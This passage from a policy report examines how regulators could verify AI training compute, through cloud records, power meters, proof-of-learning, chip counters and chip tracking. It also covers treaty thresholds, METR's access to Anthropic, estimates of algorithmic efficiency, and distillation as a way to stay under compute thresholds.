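That still leaves room for many false alarms. Suppose a provider handles 10,000 large jobs, 500 of which are training runs, and the classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of each kind. It would flag 475 training runs and 475 other jobs. Half the flags would be wrong, so a regulator could use them to decide where to ask questions, but not as proof. The classifiers also come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested them on customers who want to avoid detection.

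A provider sees only its own chips. If a developer uses several providers, someone has to add up their records, and no outside provider can report on chips in a developer's own data centre. Google, Meta and xAI run their own large data centres, so for some of the biggest training runs the provider and the developer are the same company.

Biden's executive order on AI would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules but did not finalise them before Trump revoked the order. Ansari treats the order as evidence that such reporting is feasible, though its accuracy was never tested against customers who had a reason to hide their training runs.

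### Power and network measurements

Training draws a lot of power at a steady rate, so an electricity meter provides evidence that doesn't come from the developer's software. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, which used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, or 150 kilowatts on average.

An inspector can roughly estimate the number of operations in a training run from the energy it used. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt per chip, so each kilowatt-hour powers one chip for about an hour. At 40 per cent utilisation, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes 7 million H100-hours and therefore about 7 million kilowatt-hours. If a company reported a run of that size in a building that used only 1 million kilowatt-hours, its figures would be inconsistent.

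Power monitoring is better for setting an upper limit on training compute than for giving an exact count. Newer chips perform more operations for the same energy, so the inspector has to know which chips are in the building. The meter also measures the building's total power use, including work other than AI training. Climate simulations and molecular modelling can draw power in much the same way as AI training, and Ansari found no published study of how often inspectors using power monitoring would mistake one for the other.

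Sensors on the cables between groups of chips could help verify a reported figure by showing whether thousands of chips are working on a single job. Chips training one model have to exchange data constantly, whereas chips answering separate customers' requests can work mostly in small groups. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) both propose measurements outside the chip, which might also work on older chips that lack the security features of newer ones.

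### Repeating part of a training run

A developer can save snapshots of a model's parameters during training. If it also records the data used between two snapshots, someone else can start from the earlier one, repeat the training steps and check whether the result matches the later one. Jia and colleagues introduced this idea in 2021 as proof-of-learning, a way for developers to prove they had trained a model themselves.

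*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapts an earlier verification method for regulation. Software built into each chip would periodically save the parameters in its memory and compute a hash of them. A hash is a short string that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. The chip would store the hashes or send them to a server that the inspector trusts. The developer would also keep a transcript of each declared run, with its data, settings and saved parameters.

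Inspectors would then pick a sample of chips and check that the hashes match the developer's declared runs. To verify the transcript, they would repeat randomly chosen segments. If a share f of the segments is false and the inspectors repeat n of them, their chance of finding at least one false segment is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5 per cent of the segments were false, repeating 60 would give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. The same formula applies to sampling chips. If 1 per cent of a company's chips had been used for an undeclared run, inspectors would need to sample about 300 for the same chance of finding one, however many chips the company had. But they must choose the chips from a complete list, so this check also depends on the inventory.

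Repeating a segment also lets inspectors measure its operations on their own hardware and scale the result up to the whole run. Repeating 1 per cent of a 10^26 FLOP run would take 10^24 FLOP, or about a month on 1,000 H100s, which is expensive for a regulator.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a test that uses only forward passes, which take less compute than retraining. A model tends to predict text slightly better just after training on it. An inspector can therefore take a snapshot of the model and compare its predictions on the data the developer says it was just trained on with its predictions on other data. This could help to confirm the number of training tokens, an input to the architecture-based estimate. Choi and colleagues tested the method on models much smaller than today's leading ones.

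Repeating a training run cannot confirm all the compute that counts toward a legal total. Generating synthetic data doesn't change a model's parameters, so successive snapshots would not show how much compute was used for it. An inspector would have to look for that in the workload logs.

Ansari lists these methods as needing research and development because nobody has a version that is both efficient and provably secure. Zero-knowledge proofs would protect the developer's secrets because they can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, but Shavit considered them too inefficient for training runs of this size. He suggested that the developer and the inspector instead run the checks on a neutral cluster that both trust.

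### Counters built into chips

A chip that counted its own operations could report a total without anyone estimating utilisation. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, memory use, power and traffic with other chips. They are meant to help engineers find faults and improve performance, so they lack the tamper protection an inspector would want.

Ansari compares three designs. The cheapest would adapt the existing counters. Another would seal a separate processor in an enclosure with the AI chip to monitor all the instructions and data going in and out. This design is easier to protect, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published measurements of how much it would slow the chip. The third would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each tracking an allowance that falls as the chip works. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors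 would take up only half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

Ansari suggests adapted counters for domestic regulation, where companies have reason to cooperate, and sealed processors for agreements between countries. Neither is close to widespread use. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the hardware, and that it would take another four years for enough of it to reach data centres. If work had started in 2026, enough hardware would be in place some time between 2031 and 2034.

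Even a perfect counter would not give the legal total, because it would include recomputed activations, which the EU lets providers leave out, as well as failed experiments and safety tests. The company would still need logs to show which operations belonged to which activity. The counter would serve as a check that the logs cover all the work the chip did.

The H100 chip includes a trusted execution environment, a protected area where even the chip's owner can't inspect or change the code. In principle, a developer could use it to prove to a regulator only that a training run stayed below a threshold, without revealing the model's design or data. According to Ansari, the version on AI chips did not yet support jobs that use several chips together, whereas the largest training runs use many thousands.

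### Finding runs that nobody declared

All these checks are easier when the inspector knows where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) covers cases where the inspector doesn't. It divides enforcement into three tasks: making sure monitored chips follow the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. It concludes that finding hidden chips is the task most likely to become impossible as inspectors need to detect smaller amounts of computing.

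Satellites can find large facilities by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs large cooling towers or water chillers, which look out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips needs only the kind of cooling found on hospitals and hotels. In one test, a classifier searching satellite images for data centres found every facility above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size.

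Electricity records are also less useful for smaller data centres. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, which inspectors could check one by one. For those above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. Many other businesses use as much power as these smaller sites.

Sales records can help narrow the search. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of the rest are traceable too, but that would still leave around a million chips with no known owner. Epoch AI also used public documents and satellite images to find the buildings that house the chips. It located just 15 per cent of the chips this way, though it looked only for the largest sites.

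Tracking new chips looks more practical because few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. A registry could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre. Ansari also describes checking a chip's location afterwards by timing its replies to messages from servers in known places. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years.

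Verifying training compute under EU and US state laws is a narrower problem than verifying it under a treaty. These laws mainly concern companies that offer models to the public, so a regulator usually knows that a model exists and who made it. The regulator doesn't know how much computing went into the model, but most of it probably took place on chips that the company openly owns or rents. An accurate inventory of chips and complete logs therefore matter more for these laws than satellite imagery. Undeclared sites matter more for models that a company or government keeps for internal use.

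### Thresholds in treaty proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements on AI or for ways to verify them. Four include compute thresholds: those by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Scher and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre, all from 2025. Unlike the laws in force, these four would ban training above a certain amount of compute. Three of them would also monitor or license smaller runs. The last column of the table shows how many H100s it would take to reach the ban threshold in a year at 40 per cent utilisation.

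| Proposal | Monitoring or licence above (FLOP) | Ban above (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach the ban in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Not specified | 10^25 | 800 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 | 80 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 | 10^27 | 80,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | 80,000 |

Satellite detection is suited only to a ban at 10^27 FLOP. A facility with 80,000 H100s would be eight times the size at which detection starts to become unreliable, although Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a determined government could hide one nearly as large. Lower bans would depend on tracking almost every chip. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would have stopped DeepSeek-V3, and one at 10^25 FLOP would have stopped Llama 3.1 405B, both of which have already been released.

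Scher and colleagues would move chips into monitored facilities, including clusters as small as 16 H100s, and ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Two other proposals add a limit on cluster speed. Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters above 10^19 operations per second, about the peak speed of 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre would ban those above 10^20. A speed limit is easier to check than a limit on total compute, because an inspector can count the chips without knowing how long they ran or what they did.

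### Inspecting another country's data centres

An inspector from a rival country needs good evidence, but developers are least willing to share it with a rival. A full training transcript contains the data, the settings and the model's parameters, which is enough to copy the model. The European Commission would face a milder version of this problem if it wanted to verify a training run on chips in the United States or China.

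The proposals by Baker and colleagues and by Harack and colleagues address this by combining several kinds of evidence, so that no single source has to be complete. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, both include on-site inspectors, surprise inspections, tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms inside and outside the chips, cryptographic proofs of training, interviews and whistleblower protection. Baker and colleagues organise their proposal into six layers, and would also have inspectors rerun declared workloads and require companies to report how they use their computing. Harack and colleagues would instead add chip factory inspections, power consumption monitoring and official approval before training starts.

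Some of this evidence reveals very little, since a hash doesn't disclose the parameters behind it and a power meter doesn't disclose the training data. The more informative checks need either a neutral cluster or hardware that both sides trust not to leak. Ansari doubts that anyone can build hardware that a government could never break into, and proposes the more realistic standard of hardware that shows clear signs of tampering. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly relies on seals, cameras and visits when it inspects nuclear sites.

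Physical inspections require no new technology, but they need many staff and can't cover a data centre continuously. Ansari cites earlier work describing a top level of assurance for AI audits, with short-notice visits and destructive testing of sample hardware, and judges it not yet feasible. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility. They leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and they don't assess commercial and sovereignty objections, which they acknowledge may block an agreement before technical limits do.

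### METR's access to Anthropic

In November 2026, METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The assessment shows how an outside check can work when a company agrees to it. METR needed some of the confidential data that an audit of training compute would require, though it did not audit any model's compute.

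Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held around fifteen interviews. They received no payment, although Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which included training compute for different parts of model development, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts.

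In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not public, and METR had the right to say when a redaction affected its findings. METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but it reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

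In a post quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors speed up their own research. Companies would make the same argument to a regulator about a training transcript, which would reveal even more about how they build their models.

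Access allowed METR to question Anthropic's own account. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. METR also read a private version of that report. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR used the private version's figures to calculate a speedup of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's main indicators, and that METR argued "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

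METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, although it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. A developer just below 10^26 FLOP similarly has to judge whether it has crossed a threshold when it classifies itself under the state laws.

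Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned for the assessment to include a check of how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, but that Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for data. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand information and fine a company that refuses.

METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer that Anthropic made during its discussions with METR, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

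Redactions mattered less in an earlier assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR stated that, apart from the cases it noted, none of the companies had withheld anything important to its conclusions. Redactions may have mattered more in the November assessment because it dealt with how Anthropic improves its models.

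Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would monitor compute allocation, among other measurements, which would cover the part that METR did not get to finish. McCandlish described the programme as separate from METR's assessment.

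## Algorithmic efficiency and fixed thresholds

A training run of 10^25 FLOP produces a more capable model today than it did in 2023, because developers have found better training methods and data. The same compute figure, even if perfectly verified, can therefore indicate different capabilities in different years. How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date depends on how fast these methods improve, and researchers disagree widely about that rate.

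### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a training method gets from a given amount of compute. Researchers usually measure an improvement by the compute it saves at a fixed level of performance. If a new method needs 10^25 FLOP to match a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP with the old method, the efficiency gain is 3. Effective compute combines this gain with the physical count of operations:

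effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

A run of 10^25 FLOP with the new method therefore has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the amount the old method would need to achieve the same performance.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay from Epoch AI, compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which is five years older. The two models took about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on a test of general knowledge. The comparison suggests that efficiency rose two- to fivefold a year.

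The term "algorithmic" is slightly misleading because these measurements usually include gains from better data. The essay argues that data may account for much of the improvement, since developers now filter their training text heavily and spend billions of dollars on material for particular tasks.

### The historical estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the most widely used historical estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known sizes, amounts of training data and losses on standard texts. They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues:

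L = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

L is the loss and E is its floor. P and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from data.

This law takes no account of when a developer trained the model. It predicts the same loss for a 2013 model and a 2023 model of equal size with equal amounts of data. Ho and colleagues added time by letting each parameter and each token count for more every year:

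effective P = P × e^(at) and effective D = D × e^(bt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. Researchers fit a and b to account for how much better newer models perform than their size and data predict. Because training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, effective compute grows at the combined rate a + b, so the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every (ln 2)/(a + b) years.

The team estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a fall of about 2.7-fold a year. They also tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten best gave a similar median of 7.8 months but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

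Developers increased their compute and improved their methods at the same time, so it is hard to tell from the data which of the two made a model better. Ho and colleagues also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI's essay, whose author also led the 2024 study, cites the researcher Parker Whitfill, who argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

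### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Several newer studies use benchmark scores instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. To estimate how much extra compute raises scores, the researchers compared Llama models of different sizes within each of three generations, because Meta had used the same methods and data throughout a generation. They then attributed any improvement among leading models that extra compute did not explain to better methods.

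The central estimate is that required compute falls sixfold each year, but this depends heavily on the Llama generation used. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold fall and Llama 3.1 alone a twentyfold fall, with intervals that together run from 1 to 50.

The highest current estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in Berkeley. For each of several capability levels, the post tracks the least compute that any model had used to reach it between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year, while a weighted average gave 60-fold. In a comment on the post, the author said he preferred the median because outliers affect it less. He forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

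This method can produce absurd results when a line is fitted to only a few models. In an essay, Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve 240-million-fold in a year. The best guess in the essay, which includes gains made after pretraining, is a tenfold improvement a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

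The most recent estimate is much lower. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates and concluded that algorithmic efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The main estimate, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), measures the fall in the inference compute needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. To separate better methods from cheaper chips and changes in competition, that paper tracked the prices of models that anyone can run and divided out the fall in hardware prices. Measuring inference compute suits Tadepalli's question, which is how much research AI systems could do on a fixed supply of chips, but it is only indirect evidence about training.

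### Gains that depend on scale

These estimates give a single rate for models of all sizes. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether that is realistic by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations saved less than half the compute on their own. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total gain, but the measured gain from combining them was 7.9-fold.

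The exception was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest loss and about a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. The researchers extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, and estimated a 352-fold gain. They counted a further 3.7-fold gain from dividing compute better between parameters and data, as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended.

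Together with smaller innovations, the two scale-dependent changes increased algorithmic efficiency 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. The two changes account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the whole period may have been only about 20-fold.

The evidence for these large gains comes from scaling experiments whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the results have to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cautions that developers may have found methods that favour large runs because they were planning large runs, and that they might find different methods if compute stopped growing.

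If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a company training below a threshold gets less benefit from new methods than one training far above it. Capabilities would then spread to small runs more slowly than the average rate implies. A limit on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, because some methods help only in large runs.

However, Mertens and colleagues found rapid gains among small models. In their data, which end in March 2025, the compute that major developers needed to reach a low score on a broad knowledge test fell 50-fold, from about 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. Shared advances and companies' own techniques contributed about equally. Mertens and colleagues measured finished models, which benefit from better data and later training stages that Gundlach and colleagues did not test. Compute totals also usually omit the compute used for a larger model that generated the training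 data, so the true reduction may be smaller. Neither study measured how much developers can reduce the compute for a model that originally needed 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

### How long 10^26 takes to become 10^25

A constant halving time gives a simple formula. If a capability needs C operations today and required compute halves every h months, then after t months it needs:

C × 2^(−t/h)

With a halving time of eight months (h = 8), a capability that took 10^26 FLOP takes 1.25 × 10^25 after two years and 10^25 after about 27 months. This tenfold fall equals the gap between the US and EU thresholds. For any h, a tenfold fall takes about 3.3 halving times.

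| Estimate | Fall in required compute per year | Halving time in months | Months for 10^26 to become 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 11.2 | 37 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 9.0 | 30 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7-fold | 8.4 | 28 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 4.6 | 15 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 | 12 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 2.9 | 10 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 2.0 | 7 |

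The central estimates range from seven months to just over three years. The uncertainty within a single study can be as large. The 2024 study's confidence interval runs from 15 to 48 months.

Suppose a developer trains a model with just over 10^26 FLOP in January 2027, and the model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon. The laws of California, New York and Illinois would all cover it. A few months later, a competitor with slightly better methods could train an equally dangerous model with less than 10^26 FLOP, and none of the three laws would cover it.

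The EU's presumption of systemic risk would last longer. With an eight-month halving time, the competitor could not get below 10^25 FLOP until about April 2029. That date would be February 2030 at the lowest rate in the table and August 2027 at the highest. After that, the Commission would have to designate the model individually.

The formula becomes less reliable the further ahead it is projected. At 60-fold a year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would need less than 5 × 10^20 after three years, which a single H100 could supply in about two weeks. Nobody has shown that such a small run could match a leading model. Ho and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own, much lower rate. At that rate, efficiency would have improved 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but they did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data.

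The halving time could also shorten if AI systems speed up research on training methods. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that this may already be happening. If efficiency gains alone came twice as fast, an eight-month halving time would become four months, and the gap between the thresholds would close in 13 months instead of 27.

### Wider access and higher peaks

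Better methods help the largest developers as well as the smaller ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects: more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer can reach a higher level with the same budget (the performance effect).

They illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. As methods improve, the large investor is the first to train a model with a new capability, followed by the mid-sized company and then the individual. By the time the others catch up with that model, the large investor has trained one with more advanced capabilities.

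Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a capability, so a model with that capability can fall below a compute threshold. Cheaper hardware doesn't change that number, but it lets more companies afford to train models above the threshold. At the prices and hardware trend that Heim and Koessler used in 2024, the cost of matching a $70 million run of 10^26 FLOP would fall to about $3 million after 27 months if better algorithms halved the required compute every eight months.

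The performance effect can keep the most capable models above a fixed threshold as long as leading developers keep spending more on compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Combined with the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress, this implies that effective compute grows about 11-fold a year. A developer whose training compute follows this trend moves further above 10^26 FLOP each year, even as the capabilities of its older models become achievable below that threshold.

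Leading models could also improve without using more compute. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, leading models gained about 0.55 points a year, and better methods would have added about 0.3 points (range 0.1 to 0.5) at constant compute. Mertens and colleagues find that greater compute alone can account for the entire rise in the top score. But Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If that continued, the best models might stay near a threshold instead of moving further above it.

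Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the largest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". They reason that these developers will probably encounter dangerous capabilities first. Governments then have a limited period to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, before others can reproduce those capabilities. These developers might also use their better models for defence, such as finding software flaws before attackers do.

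This argument is weaker for harms that need only a fixed level of capability. A model that can help someone make a pathogen remains dangerous even when it is two years behind the best models. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that even a more advanced model may not defend against such harms, and name biotechnology as a field that may favour the attacker.

### Lowering, raising or indexing the number

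Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on which models the law is meant to cover. If the aim is to cover all models above a fixed level of capability, the threshold has to fall as training methods improve. If the compute needed to reach that level halves every eight months, the threshold has to be cut tenfold every 27 months. A threshold meant to cover only the leading models has to rise with the compute they use, which at 4.1-fold growth a year means a tenfold increase about every 20 months.

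Existing laws offer support for both falling and rising thresholds. The US state laws define catastrophic risk by an absolute amount of harm, which favours a falling threshold. But they call the models they cover "frontier" models, which suggests that the group should change as the most advanced models improve. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours a rising threshold. A model that was among the most advanced in 2023 could lose that status without becoming any less dangerous.

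The AI Act gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons to amend its compute threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the aim is to cover a fixed capability, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it if the aim is to spare small developers.

Lowering the threshold preserves coverage of dangerous capabilities but brings in more developers, many of them with harmless models. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost only about $700,000. Smaller runs are also easier to hide from inspectors. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers an international ban on training above a compute limit and argues that governments would have to lower the limit whenever dangerous models could be trained below it. This strategy would probably stop working if a single consumer graphics chip could train such a model. Barnett therefore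 also proposes restrictions on research that makes training more efficient. None of the laws in force contain such restrictions.

Raising the threshold keeps the number of regulated companies small and directs attention to models with new and poorly understood capabilities. It also exempts older models and new ones that match their capabilities. This is reasonable if society has adapted to those capabilities, but growth in leading developers' training compute does not show that it has.

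A legislature could avoid repeated amendments by indexing the threshold, so that it changes automatically by a fixed percentage each year, but the percentage is difficult to choose. After two years, a threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP and fell with algorithmic progress would be 2.3 × 10^25 at the lowest rate in the table and 2.8 × 10^22, about 800 times lower, at the highest. Raising the threshold with the largest known training run would avoid the need to estimate algorithmic progress, but would require compute figures that leading developers seldom publish.

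A threshold set in effective compute would account for efficiency gains, but a regulator would have to choose a reference method for measuring them, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency gain of these models grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of 2 when measured against ordinary dense transformers. Two countries with different reference methods could therefore assign the same model very different totals, even if they agreed on the number of operations in the training run.

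*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, recommended that policymakers be able to replace a threshold's metric as well as update its value. Replacing compute as the metric may become necessary if models with dangerous capabilities can be trained with so little compute that a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover thousands of ordinary developers.

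## Distillation and synthetic data

Besides using better training methods, developers can get a capable model from little compute through distillation, which trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher that is usually larger or more capable. The EU doesn't count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total, and the US state laws don't address whether to count it, so a student can be much more capable than one would expect from its reported compute.

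### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only which token came next in the text. A teacher model provides more information because it gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The cat sat on the", it might give "mat" a probability of 0.6, "sofa" 0.3 and "floor" 0.1. The student model then learns that "sofa" was a reasonable guess, even if the next word in the text was "mat".

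For each token, the student's loss is:

loss = −Σ p(a) × log q(a)

The sum covers every token a in the vocabulary, where p(a) is the teacher's probability for that token and q(a) is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. Ordinary training uses the same formula, but with p(a) equal to 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all the others. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version with a "temperature" that can make the probabilities more even. A temperature of 1, which gives the formula above, produced the best students.

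This method needs the teacher's probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model seldom provide in full. A simpler method is to train the student to predict the teacher's written answers, just as it would be trained on text written by people. These answers are synthetic data, and anyone who can query the teacher can collect them.

### When distillation saves compute

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to find out when distillation beats ordinary pretraining. Using the common approximation of two operations per parameter for a forward pass, their formula for the total compute is:

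C ≈ 6 × P_S × D_S + 2 × P_T × D_S + 6 × P_T × D_T

P_S and P_T are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens each is trained on. The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute for the teacher's forward passes on the student's data, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher.

If a suitable teacher already exists, distillation produces a better student than ordinary pretraining with the same compute, but only up to an amount of compute that rises with the student's size. Beyond that amount, ordinary pretraining catches up. If the developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, ordinary pretraining always gives a better model. Training a teacher can still be worthwhile if the developer will use it for several students or also plans to offer it to customers.

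In distillation experiments, improving the teacher model eventually made the student model worse, because the student could no longer imitate it well. Some students also outperformed their teachers. A regulator therefore couldn't infer a student's capability from its teacher's compute alone.

For students with at least 10 billion parameters and total compute of at least 10^25 FLOP, Busbridge and colleagues calculate that the best plan divides the compute equally between training the teacher, running it, and training the student. Under EU rules, a developer that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP this way could leave out the teacher's training and report 8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold of 10^25. Unless it needed the teacher anyway, it would get a better model by using the same compute for ordinary pretraining, but that would put it above the threshold.

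This extrapolates far beyond the study's runs. None used more than 512 billion tokens, so training even the largest model could not have taken much more than 4 × 10^22 FLOP.

### A student of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models show that distillation can take little compute when the student is already pretrained. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company fine-tuned six open models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 text samples. An intermediate version of R1 generated about 600,000 of them, and most of the rest came from the data used to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3. One student, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, has 32 billion parameters.

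The samples averaged 5,355 tokens, which makes 4.3 billion tokens in total. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, like the V3 model it came from. If R1 had generated all the samples and the student had trained on them once, the compute would have been:

- Generation: 2 × 37 × 10^9 × 4.3 × 10^9 ≈ 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP
- Training: 6 × 32 × 10^9 × 4.3 × 10^9 ≈ 8.3 × 10^20 FLOP

Distillation took about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP in total. Pretraining the base model took roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming Alibaba used the 18 trillion tokens it reports for this model family. Distillation therefore added only about 0.03 per cent to the pretraining compute.

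The true share was somewhat higher. DeepSeek went through the data two or three times, which raises the figure to between 0.06 and 0.08 per cent. It also generated several answers to each question and kept only the correct ones, but did not report how many it discarded. Creating the data, however, took only about 5,000 H800 chip-hours. Even at full 8-bit speed, those chips could have performed at most 3.6 × 10^22 operations in that time, about 1 per cent of the compute used to pretrain the base model.

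The table compares the student's scores with those of three other models on a school mathematics competition (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench):

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
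| Qwen2.5-32B after distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

DeepSeek did not report the base model's scores on these tests, so the best comparison is with the version it trained by reinforcement learning. That training ran for over 10,000 steps, with 512 answers per step. If the answers were as long as the distillation samples, it took about 7 × 10^21 FLOP. This is roughly three times as much compute as distillation used, excluding the discarded samples, and it produced a weaker model.

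These tests cover only reasoning and programming, and part of the improvement comes from inference compute, because the student generates long reasoning before answering. Even so, the gain is very large for a change of less than 0.1 per cent in the student's own training compute.

### Whose compute should count

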